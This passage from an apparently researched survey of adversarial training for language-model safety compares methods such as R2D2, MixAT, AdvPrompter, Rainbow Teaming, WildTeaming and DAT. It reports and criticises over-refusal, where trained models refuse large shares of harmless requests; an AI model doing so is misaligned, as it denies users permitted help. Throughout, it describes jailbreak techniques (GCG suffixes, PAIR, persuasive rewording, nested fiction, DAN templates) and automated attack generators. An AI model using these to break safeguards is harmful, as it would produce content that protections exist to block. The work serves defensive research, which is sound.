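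The released R2D2 model also behaved differently from this later version. Both runs lasted 500 updates, yet GCG computed directly against the released model succeeded on only 5.5% of the HarmBench behaviours. Its over-refusal had not faded either. In the 2025 retest it refused 66.4% of XSTest requests, the same rate that Lan and colleagues found in their own model after 250 updates, when recomputed GCG already succeeded on 41.5% of behaviours. At roughly the same level of over-refusal, the released model was much more robust to GCG.

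Differences in the training set-ups may explain this. The original run appears to have used far more ordinary conversations per update, and perhaps more attack prompts. LoRA could also have had an effect. Whatever the reason, the rise in ASR during Lan and colleagues' run does not show that the original model's ASR rose in the same way.

The released model refused 70% of harmless questions phrased like HarmBench requests, but persuasive rewording got harmful answers on 65% of behaviours. Broad refusal does not fully explain these results, because a model that simply refused too much would also have turned down many of the reworded requests. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests based largely on their wording, rejecting blunt requests on alarming subjects and anything that ended in a suffix, but missing the same harmful intent in a polite paragraph.

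Lan and colleagues limit their claims because they studied one 7-billion-parameter base model, trained with LoRA from a single random seed, and recomputed only two kinds of attack. With another seed, the model might have started answering harmless questions earlier or kept its robustness longer. Their usefulness test was small, and they describe it as a sanity check.

Those limits apply to the account of how refusal develops during training. They matter much less for the criticisms of the original model, which rest on separate tests of the released weights. The claim that R2D2 made this model highly resistant to standard GCG attacks has held up, since the 2025 retest again found almost no successes. However, the model refused about two-thirds of the safe requests in XSTest, which contradicts the claim that R2D2 preserved general performance. The 2024 tests did show improved resistance to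 other attacks, but the improvement against PAIR and TAP was too small to stop an attacker who could choose the method.

It is still unclear whether dynamic suffixes improve on ordinary refusal training. A developer could test this by training several models with R2D2 and several others to refuse the same requests without suffixes, then recomputing the attacks against each model. The models compared would need to refuse harmless requests at the same low rate, because otherwise the one that refuses most will look the safest.

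## Ways to reduce the cost of attack search in training

Even though R2D2 reuses old suffixes, training a 7-billion-parameter model with it took 128 A100-hours. Faster variants of GCG would cut the search time to about a third at best. Developers can reduce it further by training on shorter suffixes, having another model write the suffixes, or using reworded requests that need almost no search. These changes make the training attacks weaker or more out of date than a real attacker's, so developers have to weigh the time saved against the robustness lost.

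### Shorter suffixes

Longer suffixes tend to be stronger attacks, and attackers can use more than GCG's default of 20 tokens. Training on equally long suffixes would slow the search. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training on suffixes with a length of order $\sqrt M$ is enough to resist suffixes of length $M$.

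The proof is for a linear transformer, a one-layer version of the attention mechanism in language models with the non-linear steps removed. It solves regression problems stated in its prompt. Each prompt gives $N$ worked examples, each consisting of a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers and a label $y_i=w^\top x_i$. The rule $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples and apply it to a new vector. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and can move the vector in each one by a distance of up to $\epsilon$, but the labels stay the same.

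Suppose the rule is "multiply by 3". The prompt gives the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and asks about 4, so the correct answer is 12. The attacker appends a copy of (1, 3) with its first number changed to −1. The new pair, (−1, 3), fits the rule "multiply by −3" and pulls the model's answer below 12.

Fu and colleagues trained the model, on paper, against suffixes of $M_{\text{train}}$ examples and worked out its average error against suffixes of $M_{\text{test}}$ examples. They proved that

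$$\text{error}\;\le\;C\left[\,d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}\,\right]$$

Here $C$ is a fixed constant. Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, and it grows with $(\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}})^4 = M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$. The damage from an attack grows with $M_{\text{test}}^2$. Training reduces the model's reliance on its examples by a factor that grows with $M_{\text{train}}^2$. This factor enters the squared error twice, which gives the training length its larger exponent.

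For a training length of 20, the sums are:

| Training length | Attack length | $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ | Last term, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 20 | 120 | 0.55 | 36 |
| 49 | 120 | 0.22 | 1 |

If attackers lengthen their suffixes sixfold, from 20 to 120 tokens, the developer can restore the original bound by lengthening the training suffixes about 2.4 times, from 20 to 49 tokens. The theorem doesn't imply that training on 11 tokens, about the square root of 120, is enough against 120, because "of order $\sqrt M$" leaves out a constant factor. The result gives the rate at which training length must grow, but not the length to start from.

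### How far the proof carries over

Fu and colleagues give several reasons to think the result applies to chat models. GCG represents each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and replacing a filler token with an adversarial one moves that vector a distance of $\sqrt2$. Choosing a suffix therefore resembles making a bounded change to appended examples. In earlier experiments, linear transformers also behaved like ordinary ones in some respects.

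The linear transformer setting differs greatly from jailbreak training, however. The linear transformer has no refusals to learn, and its attacker only tries to make the answer wrong, whereas a jailbreak aims to produce particular content. The proof covers training on a simplified loss that is never smaller than the real one. It also assumes that the suffix length is at most on the order of the original prompt length, which is a poor fit for a 120-token suffix on a one-sentence request.

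Another problem is that the full bound is never below $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the average squared size of the correct answers. Fu and colleagues define error as half the squared difference, so a model that always answered zero, whatever the prompt, would have an error of $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ under any attack. This is a quarter of the smallest value the bound can take. The theorem therefore can't distinguish a model that solves the problem robustly from one that always answers zero, just as a low ASR doesn't show whether a model refuses selectively or refuses everything. The theorem is a reason to test short suffixes on real models, but only weak evidence that they work.

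### Tests on five chat models

Fu and colleagues ran those tests on Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained six versions of each on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, with a toward loss and a utility loss but no away loss. They then attacked every version with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests.

Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate by at least 30% on every model, for all five suffix attacks and every suffix length up to 120 tokens. A 30% drop is fairly small, since an attack that had worked on 80% of requests could still work on half of them, but in many cases the drop was much larger. The success rates of two attacks, AmpleGCG and a readable-suffix version of AutoDAN, fell to nearly zero in most tests.

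Under GCG attacks, the ASR rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Under BEAST and GCQ, which the models had not trained on, the correlation appeared on only some models. On Llama 3 it was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ. The correlations are consistent with the theorem, but they do not show that the square root is necessary. If longer attacks work better and longer training suffixes protect better, the ASR will also correlate with the plain ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$.

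The time saving was moderate. The table gives the training times for two of the models and the success rates of PAIR, which uses no optimized suffix.

| Training suffix length | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, training hours | 10.2 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5, training hours | 9.1 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Vicuna, PAIR success (84% before training) | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
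| Qwen2.5, PAIR success (71% before training) | 20% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 24% | 26% |

Cutting the suffix from 50 tokens to 20 reduced training time by about a third. Vicuna took about nine hours for ordinary training and the parts of the search that don't depend on suffix length, plus roughly 0.23 hours for each suffix token. On that trend, training with 120-token suffixes would take about 36 hours, and using 20 tokens instead would save around 60% of that time. Cutting the suffix further, from 20 tokens to 5, would save less than four more hours.

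The length of the suffixes used in training made no consistent difference against PAIR, and even 5-token suffixes brought most of the improvement. Part of that improvement may come from training on more refusals, since the comparison model had no extra refusal training. DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, stopped working on Qwen2.5 after training with 5-token suffixes and on Vicuna after training with 20-token suffixes.

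The trained models also became less useful. A judge model preferred their responses to those of Davinci003, an early OpenAI model, in roughly half of cases or more. Using the same measure, Fu and Wang later found that the original Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models won 77% to 91% of comparisons. A score near 50% is therefore a substantial loss, although Fu and colleagues describe the trained models' results as comparable quality.

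### Sharing suffixes between similar requests

A developer can also save computation by starting the search for each request from a suffix optimized for similar requests. Liu, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Adversarial Tuning*, group harmful requests by similarity and search for one shared suffix per group, using only a few requests from each group. They accept a batch of token changes only if a judge finds that the suffix now works on more of a separate set of requests. They then adapt the shared suffix to each request with a further gradient-guided search.

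Suppose an attack search takes 500 steps for each of 5,000 requests, or 2.5 million steps in total. If the requests are divided into 20 groups, a 500-step search for a shared suffix on 25 requests from each group takes as much work as 250,000 single-request steps. Adapting the shared suffixes to every request in 50 steps takes another 250,000, so the total is a fifth of the original. Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that starting from a shared suffix needs fewer steps, but it applies to smooth gradient descent rather than the discrete changes of a token search.

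For each finished prompt, GPT-4 writes a safe response that explains why the request is unacceptable, and the developer fine-tunes the model on these pairs. The attack data stays fixed during this stage, and the suffixes all target the original weights. In a second stage, language models write and refine natural-language attacks against the newly trained model, and the developer fine-tunes it again on the most successful ones. The method therefore updates its attacks once, between stages, whereas R2D2 updates them throughout training.

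### Training a model to write suffixes

Training a second language model to generate suffixes reduces the work per suffix much further. Once trained, the generator reads a harmful request and writes a suffix for it in seconds. Nearly all the compute goes into training the generator.

An ordinary GCG search returns only the suffix with the lowest loss, although many of the others it tests also work. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, kept the successful suffixes and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them to generate more. For 100 requests, separate GCG searches took 122 hours, while the generator wrote 200 suffixes per request in a total of about 6 minutes.

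The 6 minutes do not include the time needed to prepare the generator. Liao and Sun collected its training data by searching on 445 requests, which would have taken about 540 hours at the same 1.22 hours per request. The generator saves time over direct search only after about 445 further requests, or somewhat later if its own training is included. A developer who needs thousands of prompts for one fixed model would benefit, but most of the benefit disappears if the generator needs retraining whenever the target changes.

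AmpleGCG would probably need retraining to be useful in adversarial training. Fu and colleagues found that it rarely worked on models trained against GCG, so its suffixes would give such models little to learn from. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recommends an improved generator as a tool for adversarial training, but tests it only as an attack.

In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to write readable suffixes, such as a short phrase that gives the request an innocent purpose, and used its prompts in adversarial training. The generator's training alternates between two steps. First, a search program builds suffixes word by word from the generator's suggestions, keeping those that read naturally and make the target model more likely to comply. The program then fine-tunes the generator on these suffixes. The suggestions improve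 with each round, so later searches start from better candidates. The search needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients.

Preparing the generator for target models with 7 billion parameters took 16 hours and 12 minutes on two A100s, or 32.4 A100-hours. At 20 A100-minutes per suffix, GCG could produce only 97 suffixes with the same compute. Once trained, the generator took one to two seconds per prompt. Producing 2,000 prompts would take about 667 A100-hours with GCG and about 33 with the generator, including its preparation, which is around 95% less compute.

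Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 prompts each for Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, paired them with refusals and fine-tuned the models once through the data. They then let the same generators try up to six new prompts per request:

| Model | Broken within six tries, before | Broken within six tries, after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 81.8% | 3.8% | 47.1% | 46.9% |
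| Mistral 7B | 93.3% | 1.9% | 59.4% | 59.1% |

These requests were not in the generators' training data, so the models had done more than memorize prompts. But the test used the same generators that had written the models' training data. When Paulus and colleagues trained the generators further against the fine-tuned models, the attacks succeeded more often, though still only about a third as often as against the original models. The fall in attack success to 2–4% therefore overstates how well the training worked, but a threefold reduction against an updated attack is still a real improvement.

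Even that comparison has weaknesses. Paulus and colleagues normally judged whether an attack had succeeded by searching the response for phrases typical of refusals. In one example they give, a model apologized and then provided the harmful content anyway, but the test counted the response as a refusal. Fine-tuning a model to begin with an apology could make such errors more common. MMLU also would not reveal over-refusal, as the later tests of R2D2 showed.

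Paulus and colleagues suggest alternating between training the generator and training the target, but they ran only one cycle. Repeating the full preparation four times would take about 130 A100-hours, as much as the original R2D2 run. Further fine-tuning might be quicker than starting again, but useful suffixes get harder to find as the target improves, and a generator that seldom succeeds gives the developer few examples of what still needs fixing. Llama 2 7B Chat has had much more safety training than Mistral, and a generator trained in the standard way succeeded against it on only 7.7% of test requests within ten tries, compared with 96.1% for Mistral. Starting from a generator already trained on another model's suffixes raised the success rate on Llama to 46.1%.

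### Replacing the token search

Continuous training removes the token search. In Fu and Wang's experiments, it took 801 to 988 seconds on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues' runs with 20-token GCG suffixes took 11.7 to 13.8 hours on mostly the same models, roughly 50 times as long, although the hardware may have differed.

The shorter runs still protected the models well in Fu and Wang's tests. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6% and PAIR's from 64.4% to 7.8%. However, training made the models less useful. Vicuna's win rate against Davinci003 fell from 77% to 37%, and Mistral's from 91% to 16%. Fu and Wang then added a penalty that evens out the strength of different directions in the embedding table, which made training up to about 200 seconds longer. The penalty raised Vicuna's win rate to 65%, but PAIR's success rate doubled to 16%.

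*MIXAT* found continuous training much less effective against PAIR, which succeeded on 55% to 80% of requests to its six models trained this way on the full schedule. The attack settings and scoring differed, and a model as unhelpful as Fu and Wang's Mistral will give fewer harmful answers. Still, the result fits the method's limits, because small changes to a blunt request may never produce anything close to a polite paragraph with the same purpose.

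### Perturbing a paraphrase

Mixed Adversarial Training (MixAT) therefore starts the continuous search from a paraphrase. Before training, another language model rewrites the harmful requests using 40 persuasion strategies from the PAP attack, such as an appeal to emotion or a supposed professional need. These rewrites cost less than a dollar per run. The method then searches

$$\mathcal N_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

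where $\mathcal R(x)$ contains the paraphrases of the request $x$, and $\delta$ is a small change to their embeddings. The limerick model might train on a paragraph from a supposed poetry teacher who needs "a short humorous verse", with the numbers behind each word shifted in whatever direction makes the model more likely to comply.

Each batch uses paraphrases with 50% probability and the original requests otherwise. The program takes ten gradient steps to find the perturbation, then updates the weights with the toward, away and utility losses. Training on the original requests matters because a model trained only on elaborate paraphrases may not learn to refuse the plain version.

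*MIXAT* compares this with two simpler methods. PAP-AT trains on the paraphrases without perturbing them. DualAT uses both kinds of attack but never combines them, so each batch contains either unperturbed paraphrases or perturbed original requests. The first figure in each table cell is the worst-case ASR, the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one attack in the suite succeeded (lower is better). The second is the share of safe XSTest requests that the model answered (higher is better).

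| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 98.8% | 90% / 98.0% | 100% / 99.2% | 100% / 98.8% |
| Continuous only | 67.5% / 50.0% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 92.5% / 52.4% | 82.5% / 42.0% |
| PAP-AT | 77.5% / 94.0% | 70% / 84.4% | 85% / 71.6% | 100% / 92.0% |
| DualAT | 22.5% / 47.2% | 37.5% / 32.8% | not tested | not tested |
| MixAT | 15% / 74.0% | 25% / 40.0% | 15% / 40.4% | 7.5% / 47.2% |

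PAP-AT and continuous training, the two methods that MixAT combines, left Zephyr vulnerable to different attacks. After PAP-AT, persuasive rewordings (PAP) worked on only 2.5% of requests, but GCG still worked on 55% and human-written jailbreaks on 57.5%. After continuous training, human-written jailbreaks stopped working and GCG fell to 12.5%, but PAIR succeeded on 55%. MixAT reduced PAIR, TAP and PAP to zero and left GCG at 12.5%. Its worst-case attack success rate is low because it addresses both methods' weaknesses in one model.

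MixAT also protected against attacks outside the training data, including BEAST, which succeeded on none of the requests to Zephyr or Llama 3. On a larger set of 240 requests, tested without GCG or human-written jailbreaks because of the time GCG would take, the worst-case ASR on Zephyr was 6.7% for MixAT and 56.2% for continuous training. MixAT was less effective on Mistral 7B, where the worst-case ASR was 52.5% and GCG alone succeeded on 40% of requests.

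MixAT's main drawback is over-refusal. The MixAT versions of Llama 3 and both Qwen models refused more than half of the safe XSTest requests. Their knowledge scores barely changed, but their conversation scores on MT-Bench fell by 15 to 23 points out of 100. The 74% of safe requests that Zephyr answered is also an uncertain figure, since models from three training runs with different random seeds answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. Their robustness varied much less.

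A developer can reduce over-refusal without retraining the model. MixAT uses LoRA, so multiplying the added weights by a number below 1 weakens the effect of the training. On Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

### How much to mix, and when to recompute

The 50% share of paraphrases is not critical. With the same short training schedule, the worst-case ASR on Zephyr was 75% without paraphrases and 22.5% with 10% paraphrases. Between 30% and 100%, it varied from 5% to 20% with no clear trend, which is unsurprising because each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. Even the 100% setting worked well, with a worst-case ASR of 12.5% and 93.6% of XSTest answered, though plain harmful requests then succeeded 7.5% of the time.

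How the attacks are combined had a clearer effect. MixAT beat DualAT on worst-case ASR at eight of the nine mixing ratios from 10% to 90%, often by a wide margin. *MIXAT* attributes this to the region each method covers. For a few example prompts, a perturbed paraphrase lay further from the original request than either a paraphrase or a perturbation alone, and closer to GCG's prompts. These few examples only illustrate the explanation, but the comparison across ratios supports the method.

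The researchers also trained a static version, computing all the attacks on the original model before training began. The worst-case ASR rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives 12.5% instead of 15% and 52.5% instead of 55%, a difference of one request in each case.

On Zephyr, the static and dynamic models answered almost the same share of safe requests, so the static model's ten-point loss in robustness, or four requests, seems to come from training on stale attacks. On Llama 3, the static model answered 56% of XSTest and the dynamic one 40%, so some of the static model's extra vulnerability may come from refusing less overall. Plain harmful requests worked on the static Llama 3 model 12.5% of the time and never on the dynamic one. Recomputing the perturbations takes little compute, so a developer has little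 reason to skip it.

### What MixAT costs

*MIXAT* estimates the training time and cost of each method as follows. A dash means that the paper lists no such run.

| Model and hardware | Continuous only | PAP-AT | MixAT | MixAT with 10% GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, two A100s | 6h40 ($20) | 2h50 ($9) | 4h00 ($11) | – |
| Zephyr 7B, one H200 | – | – | 2h05 ($11) | 16h00 ($80) |
| Llama 3 8B, three A100s | 7h10 ($32) | 3h40 ($17) | 4h50 ($22) | – |
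| Llama 3 8B, one H200 | – | – | 1h40 ($8) | 12h50 ($64) |
| Qwen2.5 14B, two H200s | 5h40 ($57) | 2h30 ($25) | 3h00 ($30) | 24h15 ($243) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, two H200s | 11h20 ($113) | 3h00 ($30) | 5h15 ($53) | – |

The paper puts the cost of R2D2's run on Zephyr at $192, about 17 times that of MixAT. MixAT's run was also cheaper than the continuous training runs, but only because it made 300 weight updates and they made 760. Each MixAT update on Zephyr took longer, about 48 seconds compared with 32 for continuous training. The shorter schedule does not explain MixAT's greater robustness, since continuous training on the same schedule left a worst-case ASR of 75%.

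The last column shows the effect of adding token search back. The researchers replaced some of the training attacks so that 10% started from GCG suffixes, 45% from paraphrases and 45% from the original requests, then added a continuous perturbation to each. They ran GCG for only 100 steps, a fifth of the usual number, but training Zephyr still went from about 2 hours to 16. The paper describes the slowdown as fivefold in one place and eightfold in another, and the training times in its table support eightfold for all three models.

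| Model | GCG success, MixAT | GCG success, with 10% GCG | Worst-case ASR, MixAT | Worst-case ASR, with 10% GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 12.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5% | 2.5% | 15% | 5% |

Worst-case ASR improved by three or four requests out of 40 on each model. Over-refusal did not rise consistently, as XSTest compliance fell from 74% to 56% on Zephyr but rose by six to eight points on the other two. The researchers considered the extra computation too high for so small a gain. That judgement depends on the developer's budget, because $64 to $243 is trivial for a company that releases a model to the public. The cost would matter more for much larger models or repeated training runs. Keeping the suffixes in a pool, as R2D2 does, or making them shorter would probably lower it, but *MIXAT* leaves such savings to later work.

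## Training on natural-language attacks written by models

MixAT's paraphrases follow a fixed list of persuasion strategies. Other developers use language models to write thousands of more varied attacks before training starts, then fine-tune the target model on them much as they would on human-written attacks.

### From a request to a training example

To get more attacks like "a funny five-line poem that rhymes AABBA", the developer of the limerick model can give a second model the plain request and a tactic, such as disguising it as schoolwork. The second model might then write a paragraph from a pupil who needs an example of comic verse by tomorrow. Rewriting can weaken or lose the original request, so a filter drops any version that no longer asks for a limerick. The developer may also send the remaining versions to the target model and keep only those that get a limerick. Each attack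 then needs a safe response. A model can write this from the plain request, which it will refuse more readily than the disguised one.

If the developer trained the target only on these attacks, it might learn to refuse any prompt that mentions a pupil and a deadline. The developer therefore adds harmless prompts with the same framing, such as the pupil asking for a sonnet, and trains the target to answer them. The schoolwork framing then no longer predicts the right response, so the target has to learn from what the pupil is asking for.

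### Rainbow Teaming

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) built such a pipeline at Meta, but without the look-alikes. They used quality-diversity search, a technique from evolutionary computing that looks for the best example of each kind, because a search that rewards only success tends to find one good trick and repeat it.

Their program keeps an archive of 100 prompts in a grid, with ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles along the other. At each step, it picks a prompt from the archive and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, so a role-play prompt about planning a crime might become a misspelled one about fraud. The target responds to the new prompt, and a judge compares the response with the one the cell's current prompt produced.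 The program then keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

The program also discards about 24% of rewrites because they are too close to the prompt they came from. Removing this filter raised the archive's success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the prompts' overlap in wording from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1. For training data, the added variety is probably worth the seven-point drop in success rate.

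Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B Chat, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They fine-tuned the model on 12 of the archives, using refusals written by the 70-billion-parameter version as the target responses, and kept the other three for testing.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
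| The same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, on 100 requests from JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| New 2,000-step search against the current model | 92% | 39% |

The first two rows greatly overstate how much training helped, because the held-out prompts came from the same search as the training prompts, with the same categories and styles, run against the model before it was fine-tuned. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked. Training had still more than halved the success rate of a renewed attack. Tests on stored suffixes overstated the robustness of the R2D2 model in a similar way. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of search and training to help, but did not run any.

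They also had no harmless prompts in the fine-tuning data. Scores for knowledge and arithmetic fell by less than one percentage point, and a reward model's helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. As with R2D2, these scores can miss over-refusal.

### Tactics from real conversations

Rainbow Teaming's researchers supplied its ten attack styles. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, took tactics from people who were using chatbots of their own accord.

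The researchers searched two public collections of chat logs for conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that got a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. After reading about 200 of these, they defined 35 tactics and had GPT-4 look for the same tactics, and for new ones, in the rest. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, which a clustering program grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics, such as opening with a content warning or presenting harm as a joke. The number of distinct tactics depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as one. The prompts combined 6.3 tactics on average, compared with 1.8 in a sample of Anthropic's human-written safety data.

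WildTeaming uses a language model to rewrite a plain harmful request with several tactics drawn at random. Two classifiers then remove versions that are off topic or no longer risky. On Vicuna 7B, WildTeaming was no better than PAIR at finding one successful attack per request (93.1% against 94.3%), but it was much better at finding several different ones, which makes it useful for collecting training data. The researchers gave each method 30 tries per request, measured how often it found one, two, three, four and five clearly different successes, and averaged the five rates. WildTeaming scored 88.1%, PAIR 59.5% and AutoDAN 19.4%.

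The team then used WildTeaming to create WildJailbreak, a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses:

| Kind of prompt | Number | How models wrote the prompts | Paired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 covered 13 categories of risk | Detailed refusal |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 imitated the wording or subject of harmful requests | Ordinary answer |
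| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | Mixtral and GPT-4 applied two to seven tactics to plain harmful prompts | Refusal written for the plain version |
| Adversarial harmless | 78,706 | The same method, applied to plain harmless prompts | Ordinary answer |

### What the harmless look-alikes do

To find out which kinds of data mattered, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples plus as many as 50,000 of each kind from WildJailbreak. In the table below, the first three columns of figures give attack success rates and the last two give the share of harmless prompts the model refused, so lower is better in all five. "DAN templates" are human-written jailbreaks that circulated online and did not come from WildTeaming.

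| Safety data added | Plain HarmBench requests | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN templates | XSTest refused | Adversarial harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Both plain kinds | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Both adversarial kinds | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
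| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

When trained without look-alikes, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Adding them cut that rate to 1.6% and raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by only 1.5 points. Scores on XSTest barely differed because its questions are short and plain, so a developer who measured over-refusal with XSTest alone would have missed the problem.

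Less predictably, the look-alikes also made the model more robust to the DAN templates. The templates' success rate fell from 36.7% to 14.0% when the researchers added both harmless kinds of data to both harmful kinds, and from 44.3% to 16.0% when they did the same with only the adversarial data. This is probably because a model trained only on harmful examples can succeed by recognizing WildTeaming's style, which doesn't help against attacks in other styles. The look-alikes share that style but are harmless, so a model trained on them can't rely on style alone.

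Training on plain requests did little to stop disguised ones, and a fifth of plain requests still succeeded after training on disguised ones. Another comparison tested existing public safety data, including Anthropic's preference data. With this data, plain HarmBench requests succeeded 66.0% of the time, more often than with no safety data. The researchers suspect that the preferred response in a pair is often better than the other but still not good enough to imitate. This is plausible, since Meta's annotators had often found both responses unsafe.

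The amount of safety data also mattered. In smaller runs with 150,000 ordinary examples, adding 2,000 safety examples gave a large improvement. It took up to 60,000 safety examples for the model to respond appropriately to more than 95% of test prompts, averaged across harmful and harmless prompts.

WildTeaming generated both the training attacks and the test attacks behind the 1.7% success rate, so the 14.0% for the DAN templates is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. Researchers still use the WildJailbreak test set, for example in *ASCENT* (2026). Because the training set is public, a model's low attack success rate on the test set may partly reflect training on the same family of prompts.

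Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks have worked less well on models that already refuse. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, 2026) ranked attack prompts by how often the target model answered them harmfully, then trained the model on the hardest ones, paired with its own safe responses. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 11.5% to 1–3% on Llama 3 8B, and from 20.1% to 1–3% on a 3-billion-parameter model. But the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%.

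Adding one harmless look-alike for every hard attack reduced refusals to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller one, but raised attack success by two to six points. These refusal rates are still far above WildJailbreak's 1.6%. The WildJailbreak run started from a base model with no refusal training and included 300,000 ordinary examples, which may account for much of the difference.

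### Distributional Adversarial Training

However many tactics a dataset contains, a finite set of prompts leaves gaps. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, start from the observation that adversarially trained models can resist an optimized attack and yet answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. They trace this to a difference between two averages. The quantity a developer wants to minimize is the population risk,

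$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where $\tilde q$ is the distribution of all natural prompts $x$ that go with harmful responses $y$, and $\delta$ is a continuous perturbation from the permitted set $\Delta$. In practice, the developer minimizes the same average over a fixed dataset.

Two errors can follow. The dataset may contain nothing like a past-tense request (a failure of coverage), or the inner search may miss the most damaging perturbation of a prompt that the dataset does contain (a failure of local search). Earlier methods focused mainly on local search, which may not reach a prompt that differs from the original as much as a translation does.

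Hu and colleagues improve coverage with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can predict a response from a prompt but can't easily do the reverse. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order, so it can take a fixed response and fill in a prompt that might have come before it. Given "Sure, here is a limerick about a cat", it might produce a question from a parent, a line from a poetry forum or a request in the past tense, without anyone having to list these styles in advance.

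For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, they sampled 1,000 prompts from LLaDA-8B-Base, an open diffusion model. They sent every prompt to the target, had a judge score the response, and kept the 16 most effective. This left 1,600 prompts out of roughly 100,000. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), then adds continuous perturbations to these prompts during training. Its loss can be written as

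$$\mathbb E_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model and $r$ is a refusal. The first logarithm is the away loss and the second gives the toward loss. Hu and colleagues compute the last term on ordinary UltraChat conversations. It penalizes the model for moving away from the response probabilities it had before training, $p_{\theta_0}$.

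This away loss has no lower limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues cut it off at a threshold. Hu and colleagues found that removing the threshold improved robustness, so they dropped it and relied on the penalty to preserve normal behaviour.

### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that training on sampled prompts can stand in for training on all natural ones. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average worst-case loss over prompts from the diffusion model. Then

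$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\;\le\;2M\varepsilon$$

provided that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that the diffusion model's prompts for a harmful response differ from the natural ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. The measure of difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

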